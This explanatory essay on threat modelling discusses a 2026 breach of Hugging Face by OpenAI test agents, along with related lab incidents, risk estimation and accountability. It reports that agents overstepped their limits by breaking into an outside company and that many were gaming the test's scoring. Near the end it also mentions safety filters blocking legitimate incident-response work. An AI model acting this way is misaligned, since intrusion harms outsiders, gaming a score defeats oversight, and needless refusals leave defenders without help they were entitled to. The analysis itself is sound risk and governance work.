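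A threat model that started from access, as the Idaho laboratory's method does, would have done better. An entry in Hugging Face's threat model that began "somebody gets into our internal systems" would have covered much of the damage without mentioning OpenAI. Many of the safeguards would be the same against a criminal, a government or a test that had gone wrong, though the source of the intrusion would still affect whom to call and who should pay.

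The harm should have appeared in the testers' own threat models, under harm to outsiders. Anthropic explains that testers might leave it out because a test with only fictional targets can seem low-risk. The company concludes that "we need to change how we model such threats".

An entry that gave the source as "rogue AI" would have no owner, which is the last defect in the list. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to this wording in the debate about the breach, arguing that it draws attention away from management's decisions. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating the breach. A public interest law group has also sued OpenAI on the grounds that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct, according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with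 landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.

The models' behaviour still belongs in the entry, because it helps to explain what went wrong. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, mostly to learn how the test's scoring system worked so they could trick it. But people at OpenAI chose the safeguards, tasks and monitoring, and only people can change them.

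### How far one incident should move an estimate

One event can justify a large change in a very low estimate. Suppose that, before July, an analyst thought AI systems acting without human direction would break into an outside company either about once a century (90% probability) or about once every two years (10%). The chance of at least one such breach in a given year is about 1% at the lower rate and 39% at the higher rate. After one breach, the probability of the higher rate rises from 10% to 81%.

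A later report should move the estimate less if its incident shares a cause with one already counted. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* described Meta's case as the third in recent weeks. But the testing firm Irregular was involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and it called them "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Google was affected too and that the four companies disclosed their cases separately. An analyst who treated the four disclosures as independent events would be counting the same cause four times.

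The Hugging Face breach had a different cause, inside OpenAI's own research systems. In the UK AI Security Institute's case, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access before the model took unauthorised actions online. These two cases are better evidence that the problem is not limited to one contractor.

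The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic began reviewing its tests two days after OpenAI's announcement and found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything. That search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* gives the size of the wider search. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. Neither rate applies to a coding assistant or to a model that is actually online and instructed to attack something.

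A period without reported incidents after July would also be weak evidence that the danger had passed. Herbosch (2026) explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

For the payments company, the breach should leave most of the threat model unchanged. It provides no evidence of how often a coding assistant omits a permission check. The company's chance of being the victim of a runaway test also remains small. If such a breach occurred every two years and 50,000 companies were equally exposed, each would face a risk of one in 100,000 a year.

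The company should reconsider its estimate of a 0.5% chance that criminals exploit a flaw within a year. OpenAI's technical report concludes that companies should no longer assume that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. It also expects criminals to use groups of agents deliberately. The models in the test had far more computing time than most criminals could afford, and some had never been released, so the estimate should not jump to 100%. But if it doubled to 1%, the company's total risk with the assistant and a separate review would rise from 0.34% to 0.68%, above its limit of 0.5%. The company should therefore ask its experts for a new estimate and extend the payment cap without waiting for their answer.

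Two other entries need a quick check. The vendor may have downloaded its open-weight model from Hugging Face, so the payments company should ask when, and whether the file still matches the developer's checksum. The company's emergency plan may also assume that a hosted AI model will help investigate an attack. When Hugging Face tried this, safety filters on Anthropic's models blocked much of the work, and Hugging Face had to switch to an open-weight model that it ran itself. The payments company should find out before an emergency whether its own tools would block this work.
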